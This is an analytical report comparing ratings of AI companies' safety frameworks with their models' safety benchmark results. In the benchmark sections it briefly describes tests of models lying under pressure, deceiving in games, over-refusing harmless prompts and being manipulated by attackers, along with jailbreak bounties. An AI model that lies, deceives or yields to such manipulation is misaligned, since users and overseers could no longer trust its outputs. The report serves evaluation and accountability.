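For one of the criteria, a company must define the most risk it is willing to accept in each area of danger. A description in words is enough, such as an event that the company means to prevent. Four of the frameworks show how the researchers turned text into marks:

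| Company | What it wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| OpenAI | A definition of severe harm: death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | 50% |
| xAI | A limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of misuse, but no limit for loss of control over a model | 50% |
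| Google DeepMind | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | 10% |

The criterion is one of three that together make up the score for defining a tolerance. That score counts for 80 per cent of a larger one, which counts for 35 per cent of risk analysis and evaluation, which in turn counts for a quarter of the total:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion is therefore worth about 1.5 points in the total. Meta finished with 21 per cent and Google DeepMind with 20, so Google DeepMind would have finished ahead if the two had scored the same on it.

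OpenAI and xAI got the same mark, although OpenAI sets its limit at thousands of casualties and xAI at a hundred deaths. The researchers gave credit for stating a limit, regardless of where the company set it, so a company that stated an appallingly high limit for every risk area could in principle score as well as Meta.

One researcher first scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They also published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so readers can look up the passage behind any mark. But we can't tell from their final agreement how often two people would have given the same mark independently, because they discussed the scores first. The physicians in Donabedian's review also agreed more often after discussion.

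In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 per cent and Meta 22 per cent, each a point higher than in the later study, although neither company appears to have changed its framework in between. If rescoring alone can shift a total by a point, Meta and Google DeepMind are effectively tied.

### Twelve low scores and a ceiling of 54 per cent

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
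|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
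| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

These figures are for documents from 2025. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The researchers chose a demanding standard from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so 34 per cent is not comparable to a school exam mark.

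The researchers calculated that a company matching the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would earn 54 per cent overall under the usual weights, three times the median. They concluded that companies could improve a great deal by copying provisions their peers have already written.

The 54 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve scores is often one on which the raters were a little generous, and that generosity adds up over 65 criteria. On 16 of the criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers mention the possibility that a company commits to a lot because it doesn't expect to build a dangerous model and so will probably never have to keep its promises.

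The room for improvement varies by group. In governance, a company that adopted every best provision would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company that lacks them has mostly just not set them up. In risk analysis, adopting every best provision would yield only 39 per cent. The researchers suspect that some of what they looked for, such as a sound way to set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, does not exist yet.

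Frameworks could commit companies to act on test results, which would tie ratings of the documents to measured risk. A company might, for instance, promise not to release a model if attackers get past its safeguards in more than 1 per cent of attempts. No company scored above 10 per cent for such numerical limits. OpenAI and Anthropic describe in words how strong their safeguards should be, which lets them decide whether a failure rate is acceptable after seeing the results. All twelve companies scored zero on a related criterion, a promise to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

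### Good documents and bad practice

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their method will score a company too low if it has careful staff but a thin document, and too high if it has a detailed document but poor follow-through. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without an independent audit.

xAI illustrates the second problem. For reporting publicly on its risks it got 75 per cent, which no company beat. Yet in July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. The mark is right about what xAI wrote and a poor guide to what xAI did.

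This difference is easy to miss, partly because SaferAI's own scale blurs it. The scale refers to evidence of partial implementation at 50 per cent and exemplary implementation at 100 per cent, although the researchers looked only at documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) followed this wording, telling readers that a full score meant a company's implementation of its measures was exemplary, and its headline also referred to practices.

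Another limit is that the researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can earn marks for defining the capability level that triggers extra safeguards, even if it sets that level so high that a dangerous model falls below it. It can also earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence.

The study contains no evidence that companies with better frameworks build safer models. The researchers write that closing the gap between the median and the 54 per cent could make a substantial difference to safety if better frameworks go with lower risk. CMS would not accept a hospital measure on that basis. Even well-supported hospital measures often failed to predict death rates, and those measures recorded the treatment patients received, while safety frameworks describe what companies plan to do.

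SaferAI also had a conflict of interest in one of the scores. It helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and then ranked that framework third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The researchers disclose this, and the high ranking doesn't necessarily mean they were lenient, because a company advised by the people who write the criteria will naturally produce a document that meets more of them. But that would mean a company could improve its score through good drafting advice alone. The conflict hardly affects the headline finding about best practices, because removing G42's marks would lower the 54 per cent by only about one and a half points.

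SaferAI rates frameworks because it sees a framework as a formal commitment about the future, whereas a research paper or model card may describe something that a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for harmful behaviour in a 2022 paper, but an outsider cannot tell from the paper whether the company still does it. Scoring frameworks alone also stops large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more. SaferAI chose practices that it thinks companies should disclose, so it considers a low score fair criticism even of a company whose private practices are better.

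Rating published documents is also a good way to find omissions. If a company has not written down who can stop a release, nobody can later hold it to a commitment on that point. A high score is much weaker evidence than a low one, because writing a commitment is far easier than keeping it.

### Grading whether a framework would work

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading much of what SaferAI leaves out. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern effectiveness: how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and how well it allows for uncertainty. Three concern adherence, including whether the company is likely to comply and whether the staff responsible have the power to do their jobs. The last two concern transparency and outside scrutiny.

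Under this rubric, a capability threshold that is too high should lower the grade. Graders look for reasoning that connects the company's threat scenarios, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk, which is similar to Donabedian's demand that researchers validate each link between care and results. A framework can follow the industry's best practices and still get a poor grade. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

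This makes the grades less reliable, because two competent people can disagree widely about how likely a company is to keep its word. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. They also give no weights, although the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. They suggest three ways of applying the rubric: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study (in which graders mark separately, discuss their reasons and then mark again), or an audit by someone with access to confidential records and staff. Only the audit would give graders much direct evidence about compliance.

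A comparison can also omit grades. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts the contents of published policies under headings such as accountability and the timing of tests. This avoids arbitrary weights, but a shared heading can hide large differences in wording. One heading covers commitments to halt development when safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" at its highest level of danger, while xAI writes only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. SaferAI gave both companies 50 per cent, so its scores also hide this difference.

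### Google DeepMind against Meta

Raters disagree most visibly about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI gives both companies 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The two raters use different criteria, so their identical scores for Google DeepMind are a coincidence.

SaferAI attributes the disagreement to what each rater counts as evidence. AI Lab Watch and similar scorecards consider safety research and model cards, and Google DeepMind has published a lot of both. SaferAI ignores both and looks for firm commitments, which Google DeepMind tends to avoid. For example, the company writes in its framework that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary".

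SaferAI's history fits this explanation. For its first ratings, in October 2024, it used all the public documents it could find, and Google DeepMind ranked second. When it considered only frameworks in 2025, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google had scored low despite some good safety research because it made few solid commitments. Part of Google DeepMind's drop therefore came from the change in which documents counted, although it is hard to know how much.

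The choice of criteria within the frameworks also matters. Meta gained most from risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. It scored 41 per cent and Google DeepMind 13, a difference of almost 3 points in the total. Google DeepMind made up most of that difference on the range of dangers covered, where it scored 75 per cent and Meta 25. Someone who thinks covering every major danger matters more than describing a few in detail could change the two weights so that Google DeepMind came out clearly ahead.

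Graders also disagree about safety frameworks specifically, so the researchers are too generous in arguing that the different ratings complement each other and do not conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded Google DeepMind's safety framework C+ and Meta's D+, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded them C and C−. Research papers and model cards can't easily explain that gap.

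Both SaferAI and the 2025 index rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Across the five companies that both rated, the rank correlation between their overall rankings is 0.7. This is only mild evidence of agreement, because with so few companies, random rankings would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in nine. Readers can reasonably trust these ratings to separate the leaders from the rest, but not to determine which company ranks third.

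### Counting what model cards disclose

Raters can also score how much a company reveals about a particular model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone can download and modify these open-weight models, and the original developer usually can't monitor what people do with them, which makes the documentation more important.

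Almost all the models (99.6 per cent) had a model card, but only 75.2 per cent had fields specifically about safety. The researchers searched the cards for safety-related words from a list based on American government guidance. Words about information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, and words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in those of 256. How much a card contained depended mainly on the developer, while a model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Meta and Google used more of the safety-related words than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

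A keyword count is a very shallow process measure, because a developer gets credit for writing that its model "may generate harmful content" even if it never tested for such content. Chae and colleagues see the same problem in many cards, which contain such disclaimers but no account of how anyone tested the model, how it failed or what kind of attack would defeat its safeguards. They want developers to report these things, along with any other models that shaped the new one's behaviour.

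Their figures also show how much a counting rule can matter. Only 21.2 per cent of the models came with an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the figure to about 40 per cent. Leaving it out is defensible, since a rule that users never see is unlikely to restrain them, but someone who wanted to know whether the developer had a policy at all would count it.

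### Promises that companies rewrite

Raters checking whether a company has kept its commitments must first decide which version of those commitments to use. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific limits on its models' capabilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits, so a rater using that version would not count Grok 4's results as a breach.

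The final version was weaker in other places too. The draft had committed xAI to having outsiders attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August, xAI dropped the first commitment and changed the second to something it "may" do. Its total score fell from 18 per cent in July 2025 to 16 per cent.

Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 defined one danger level partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. The new version also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. SaferAI lowered several marks for these changes, but Google DeepMind's total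 stayed at 20 per cent, presumably because improvements elsewhere offset them.

Some of these revisions may be sensible, since a company can discover that it set a limit in the wrong place. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing out of a commitment. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it did explain that decision at length, which makes it easier to judge.

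The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that some newer policies make a company's response depend on what its competitors do. Such a clause is understandable in a race, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But if one company lowers its standards, these clauses can allow all the others to lower theirs while still claiming to follow their frameworks.

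### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond damage to its reputation. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large developers liable for violating the commitments in their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI regulates the content of frameworks more closely, requiring companies that sign it to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria. Chae and colleagues note that the California act applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

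These rules should make a framework better evidence of what a developer does, because a false promise now carries a legal risk. A million-dollar fine is small for a company that can afford to train such a model, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could hurt it more.

Liability for broken commitments also gives companies a reason to promise less. Their lawyers will prefer "may" to "will" wherever they have the choice, even though SaferAI gives higher marks for "will". This is less of a problem under the European approach because signatories cannot leave out the difficult parts, although they can still word them loosely.

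Even perfect compliance with a safety framework would show only that the company did what it wrote. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 per cent for external auditing, one of the highest marks, for promising roughly annual reviews by an outside party in the version of the policy it scored. Anthropic limited those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed every step without checking whether its safeguards worked.

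## The AI Safety Index: practice grades beside test scores

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives AI developers letter grades for their safety practices. The evidence behind its Summer 2026 index also includes test scores for eight of the nine companies it graded, so readers can check whether companies with higher practice grades have models that do better on tests. They clearly seem to on one set of tests, but the relation is weak or uncertain on the other three.

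### How seven reviewers reach a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies mainly from a public ranking of AI models in April 2026, and made sure North America, Europe and Asia were all represented. Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June, using model cards, company policies, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey.

The indicators fall into six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The institute gave them a scale for each domain but no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain grades, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so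 on.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
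| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences in score and hide some larger ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI scored 0.27 higher and missed a C+ by 0.02. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, so the company dropped a grade by losing 0.03 points. That change could easily come from one reviewer grading more strictly. The institute still calls OpenAI's grade a C+ at one point in the new edition.

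The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential and does not say how many reviewers graded each domain, so readers can't tell how many grades went into an average or how much they differed. An average of seven similar grades deserves more trust than an average of two very different ones, but the published result would look the same.

The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also ranked highest. Not answering puts a company at a disadvantage because answering is itself one of the indicators, and because reviewers have less evidence to credit on the others. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer. The pattern may still only mean that companies that take safety seriously also answer surveys about it.

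Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework, and the summer edition raised this to a B−. In between, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have thought improvements elsewhere in the framework outweighed the lost promise, and the panel had also gained a new member. Alibaba's framework grade rose from F to D− over the same period, although the company still had no framework.

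### What the 37 indicators measure

The indicators can be sorted into the categories that Donabedian's work suggests. The percentages below show what each category's share of the overall score would be if reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally. Reviewers were free to weight them differently.

| Category | Indicators | Share of overall score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 3 | 12.5% | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy |
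| Stated process | 8 | 25.8% | The four safety-framework indicators; signing the EU Code of Practice |
| Performed process | 21 | 52.4% | Tests for dangerous capabilities; watermarking; published safety research |
| Intermediate outcome | 4 | 7.4% | Benchmark scores |
| Harm | 1 | 1.9% | Major safety incidents and the company's response |

The benchmarks are four of the nine indicators in Current Harms, which is one of six domains, so they make up about 7 per cent of the index (4/9 × 1/6). The index is therefore overwhelmingly a rating of practices, though unlike SaferAI's ratings it includes some test data.

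The figure for performed process is arguably generous, because a company's account of its own tests is strictly a stated process until someone else has checked it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. Five of the six indicators in Risk Assessment depend mainly on such accounts, as does the indicator for how a company monitors models it uses internally. Moving these six to stated process would raise that category to about 44 per cent and lower performed process to about 34 per cent.

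Outsiders can check some practices directly, such as whether a company has published its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model. Only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI has released some system prompts, and the other six publish neither.

The whistleblowing indicators show how much a company's conduct can differ from its stated policy. Two concern the written policy and a third concerns the company's record. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would learn more from this enforcement than from the policy.

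The institute similarly found that what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety diverges from how their companies behave commercially and towards legislation, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is probably right, though it is an odd conclusion for an index that gives a sixth of its overall score to published safety frameworks. The other domains let reviewers mark a company down when its conduct is worse than its framework.

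Risk Assessment comes closest to measuring whether companies do the safety work. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, which is about as close as anyone can ethically get to measuring the harm itself. Almost no company had arranged a genuinely independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used its model widely inside the company for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

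The grading scale for this domain combines how well a company tests for danger with how safe its models are. An A requires comprehensive tests and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled harm. Suppose a company runs excellent tests and finds that its model could seriously help someone build a weapon. It deserves an A for the tests and a much lower grade for the model, and each reviewer has to decide how to combine the two. A company that tested less would have had less evidence of danger to explain. Similarly, hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots find more clots and can look less safe as a result.

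Errors can also arise when the evidence is summarised. The institute credits Meta with bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. But the evidence given to reviewers describes a Meta programme limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting the model's training data. By contrast, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new general method of getting round its biological safeguards, and OpenAI offers $25,000 for a similar one. The reviewers may have known of another Meta programme, but a reader checking Meta's grade would find conflicting descriptions.

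### Four sets of tests

Two of the benchmarks come from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five tests, chosen to cover different kinds of risk, and reports an average between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. One test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias. Two AI models judge the answers on the other four.

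Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page from a Stanford laboratory that publishes test data, describes 100 blunt requests about matters such as self-harm and violence. The laboratory's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Its *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts, some dangerous and others that only sound dangerous, so a model loses marks for refusing too much as well as too little.

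The remaining test is HarmBench, with 400 requests about subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the HELM version puts each request to the model directly, whereas the original wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. A high score on the HELM version therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, although the institute's description of the test mentions resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. Stanford AIMS marks all four tests as saturated, which means that many models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them well.

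*AIR-Bench*, also from Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. The categories range from cyberattacks to defamation, and a model's score is the share of prompts it appropriately refuses. Every prompt asks for something a model should refuse, so a model that refused all requests would get full marks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a newer index of test results that avoids this problem by also scoring whether models answer harmless requests on the same subjects.

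*TrustLLM*, developed by 45 research institutions, uses more than 30 datasets and averages scores for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. It is the broadest of the four benchmarks but the least informative about differences between companies, because six of the eight scored between 0.57 and 0.60.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs a *dashboard* with six tests on which lower scores are better:

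- Agent Red Teaming measures how easily attackers can manipulate a model that is carrying out tasks.
- The virology test uses expert-level questions that specialists think a model should refuse.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, shows how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy.
- MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure.
- Machiavelli measures deception in text-based games.
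- TextQuests measures gratuitously harmful behaviour in text adventures.

CAIS selected tests on which models do not automatically improve as they become more capable. This helps in comparing companies, because otherwise the company with the most capable model could look the safest for that reason alone.

The institute says the virology test measures how often models refuse, but it counts a lower figure as better, so the figures are presumably the share of questions that a model did *not* refuse. If they were refusal rates, Mistral's model, which came last on all four benchmarks, would have refused every dangerous question.

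### Ranking eight companies twice

The fairest way to test whether practice grades track test results is to use the Safety Frameworks grade. Using the overall grade would be partly circular, because it includes Current Harms, a domain that reviewers graded using the same benchmarks. The Safety Frameworks grade avoids most of this problem, but the institute gave every reviewer the full evidence, so someone grading frameworks could have seen the benchmark scores and graded companies that did well more leniently.

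Meta had no results on any of the four benchmarks, which leaves eight companies. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the institute's tables and are not the institute's findings. The example below uses HELM Safety. Tied companies each receive the average of the ranks they would occupy.

| Company | Framework grade | Rank | HELM Safety | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
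| Anthropic | B− | 1 | 0.96 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | 0.97 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| xAI | D | 4 | 0.87 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alibaba | D− | 5.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Z.ai | D− | 5.5 | 0.81 | 6 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | F | 7.5 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | F | 7.5 | 0.67 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The squares add up to 27.5, so:

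ρ = 1 − (6 × 27.5) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 165/504 ≈ 0.67

This formula is exact only when there are no ties. The version that allows for ties also gives 0.67, and all the figures below are calculated with it. The correlation is 0.84 for the CAIS dashboard, 0.58 for TrustLLM and 0.32 for AIR-Bench.

With eight companies, a correlation of at least about 0.74, positive or negative, would occur by luck one time in 20. That is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only the CAIS dashboard's correlation passes it. Even this result needs some caution, because testing four benchmarks gives four chances of a lucky result. The chance that at least one of the four would reach 0.84 by luck is about one in 20.

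A result that misses the limit is not evidence that there is no relation. For HELM Safety, the data from these eight companies are compatible with a true correlation from about zero to above 0.9. Alibaba accounts for about three quarters of the sum of squares, and without it the correlation would be 0.95.

### Two odd averages and four missing frameworks

Google DeepMind's HELM score of 0.87 looks wrong. Its model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.75 on four of the tests and 0.00 on BBQ, for an average of 0.70. The published 0.87 is the average of the first four, so someone appears to have left out the zero. With a score of 0.70, Google DeepMind falls to seventh place on HELM Safety and the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.48.

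Leaving the zero out may still have been sensible. BBQ gives three possible answers to each question, so a model that guessed would get about a third right. BBQ counts only exact matches, so the zero more likely means that Gemini gave its answers in a form the scoring program did not accept. But Mistral's 0.14 is also well below guessing, and the institute counted it. If BBQ is unreliable for some models, the consistent solution is to drop it for all eight companies, which gives a correlation of 0.45. Counting it for every company also gives a correlation below 0.5, so the published 0.67 depends on leaving BBQ out for only one company.

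Google DeepMind's published average on AIR-Bench also looks wrong. It is 0.77, but an average can't be lower than all the scores it combines, and the scores in the four main areas of risk run from 0.81 to 0.85. xAI has the same average, so somebody may have copied the figure from the wrong column. Replacing it with the simple mean of the four areas, 0.83, raises this correlation from 0.32 to 0.44.

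The framework grades have a weakness too, because they depend on more than the frameworks themselves. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not published a safety framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− instead of an F because the reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. A comparison of framework quality with test scores should probably treat these four companies as tied.

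| Benchmark | Published averages | Google DeepMind's averages recalculated | Recalculated, with the four companies tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS dashboard | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| HELM Safety | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| TrustLLM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The correlation with the CAIS dashboard holds up best under these changes, though in the last column it is right at the threshold of significance. Alibaba has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its dashboard average covers only five tests. This matters little, because the correlation would have been between 0.84 and 0.90 if Alibaba had scored anywhere between the best and the worst of the others on that test. With the published grades, the correlation stays positive whichever company is left out, ranging from 0.76 to 0.98, but some of these values fall below the stricter significance threshold for seven companies,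 about 0.79.

The grade for Risk Assessment predicts test results less well, even though it is meant to reflect work that companies have done. Its correlation with the CAIS dashboard is 0.63, and with the other three benchmarks, using the recalculated averages, it is between 0.19 and 0.26. This is partly because the grades are so coarse, with three companies on C+ and four on F. A better explanation may be that companies get credit in this domain for looking for dangers, but a model becomes safer only when somebody fixes what the tests find.

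Even a strong correlation would not show that frameworks make models safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have the money to employ both policy writers and people who train models to refuse. A poorer company that copied their documents would get a better framework grade without changing its model.

### Alibaba, xAI and virology

Alibaba has no framework and received a D−, yet its model had the highest HELM score, 0.98. Its lead over OpenAI's 0.97 is too small to matter, but Alibaba is plainly level with the leaders on these tests. Chinese law probably explains this. According to the Future of Life Institute, national rules require security assessments before release and specify what models must refuse. Alibaba therefore has to train its models to refuse many requests whether or not it publishes a framework. Z.ai's first place on AIR-Bench, which draws partly on government regulations, fits this explanation.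 DeepSeek fits it less well, because it operates under the same rules but its model scored only 0.68 on HarmBench, the second-lowest score of the eight.

Alibaba's result is very different on the virology test, where its model failed to refuse 99.5 per cent of the questions. A safety framework mainly covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, while most of HELM Safety tests for everyday misconduct. Alibaba's D− was a fair indication of how its model would handle virology questions, though it is a poor guide to whether the model will help with a fraud.

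xAI shows the reverse. Its framework got a D, but its model failed to refuse only 43.9 per cent of the virology questions, almost as few as Anthropic's at 42.3 per cent. OpenAI's figure was 84 per cent, and Google DeepMind's was 99.5, the same as Alibaba's. Someone worried only about help with viruses would rank xAI second, and would be surprised by Google DeepMind, whose framework grade is much better.

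The virology result should be read with care because, as the institute notes, such expert advice is useful for legitimate research as well as for doing harm. A company might deliberately let its model answer virologists and try to stop abuse in other ways. xAI may also have put a strong filter on this one subject. On Agent Red Teaming, xAI scored 90.1, more than twice as bad as Anthropic or OpenAI.

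The six tests on the dashboard relate to the framework grades in very different ways:

| Test | What a lower score means | Correlation with framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Harder to manipulate | 0.92 (seven companies) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Confidence closer to accuracy | 0.87 |
| Virology | Fewer dangerous questions answered | 0.84 |
| Machiavelli | Less deception in games | 0.46 |
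| MASK | Less lying under pressure | 0.40 |
| TextQuests | Less harmful behaviour in games | 0.10 |

The strong correlations include both tests of safeguards (Agent Red Teaming and virology), while the weak ones are for tests of propensity (Machiavelli, MASK and TextQuests). This makes sense, because companies' frameworks largely describe how they will prevent misuse, and a promise to build filters does not make a model honest. But the pattern comes from six correlations among the same few companies, and people can usually find a pattern in six results. The virology correlation is also less precise than it looks. Five companies' models failed to refuse between 98.4 and 100 per cent of the questions, so their order is close to meaningless. Treating them as tied lowers the correlation to 0.75.

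xAI also shows why a good benchmark result did not guarantee a good grade. It came third on the CAIS dashboard and still got an F for Current Harms. Reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale and that people had used it to undress photographs of others, including minors. None of the four benchmarks tests what an image generator does when millions of people have access to it. In this case a single indicator about actual harm seems to have outweighed four about tests, and it is hard to argue that the reviewers should have done otherwise.

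### Objections to the index and the institute's defence

Mistral, which releases open-weight models, came last. It told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral many times without getting an answer to its survey.

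Mistral's objection is valid for some indicators, since a promise to withdraw a dangerous model means little once thousands of people have copies. But the objection doesn't explain Mistral's benchmark results, which don't depend on having a framework or answering a survey. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release their leading models for download, and both beat Mistral on all four benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, Z.ai scored 0.94 and Mistral scored 0.40.

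Open release might even make the benchmark scores too favorable. Artificial Analysis tests downloadable models on its own computers, without added safety filters, because an attacker could use them that way. A test through a company's own service would include any filters the company runs there. How fair this approach is depends on whether the concern is an ordinary customer or someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

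The Future of Life Institute defends its approach by pointing to its independent experts, its absolute standards and the evidence it publishes. Publishing the evidence is a strength, since the two odd averages came to light only because the institute printed the scores behind them. Letting experts choose the weights also lets them respond to something like the Grok images, which a fixed formula might have given almost no weight. But it also means that two reviewers can look at the same evidence and grade different things.

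The institute acknowledges several other limits. Companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often can't distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. Safety culture is hard to observe, and the index may undervalue it. One reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute says readers should treat benchmark results as a floor. It lists deaths, damage to mental health and the concentration of power among the harms its tests largely miss.

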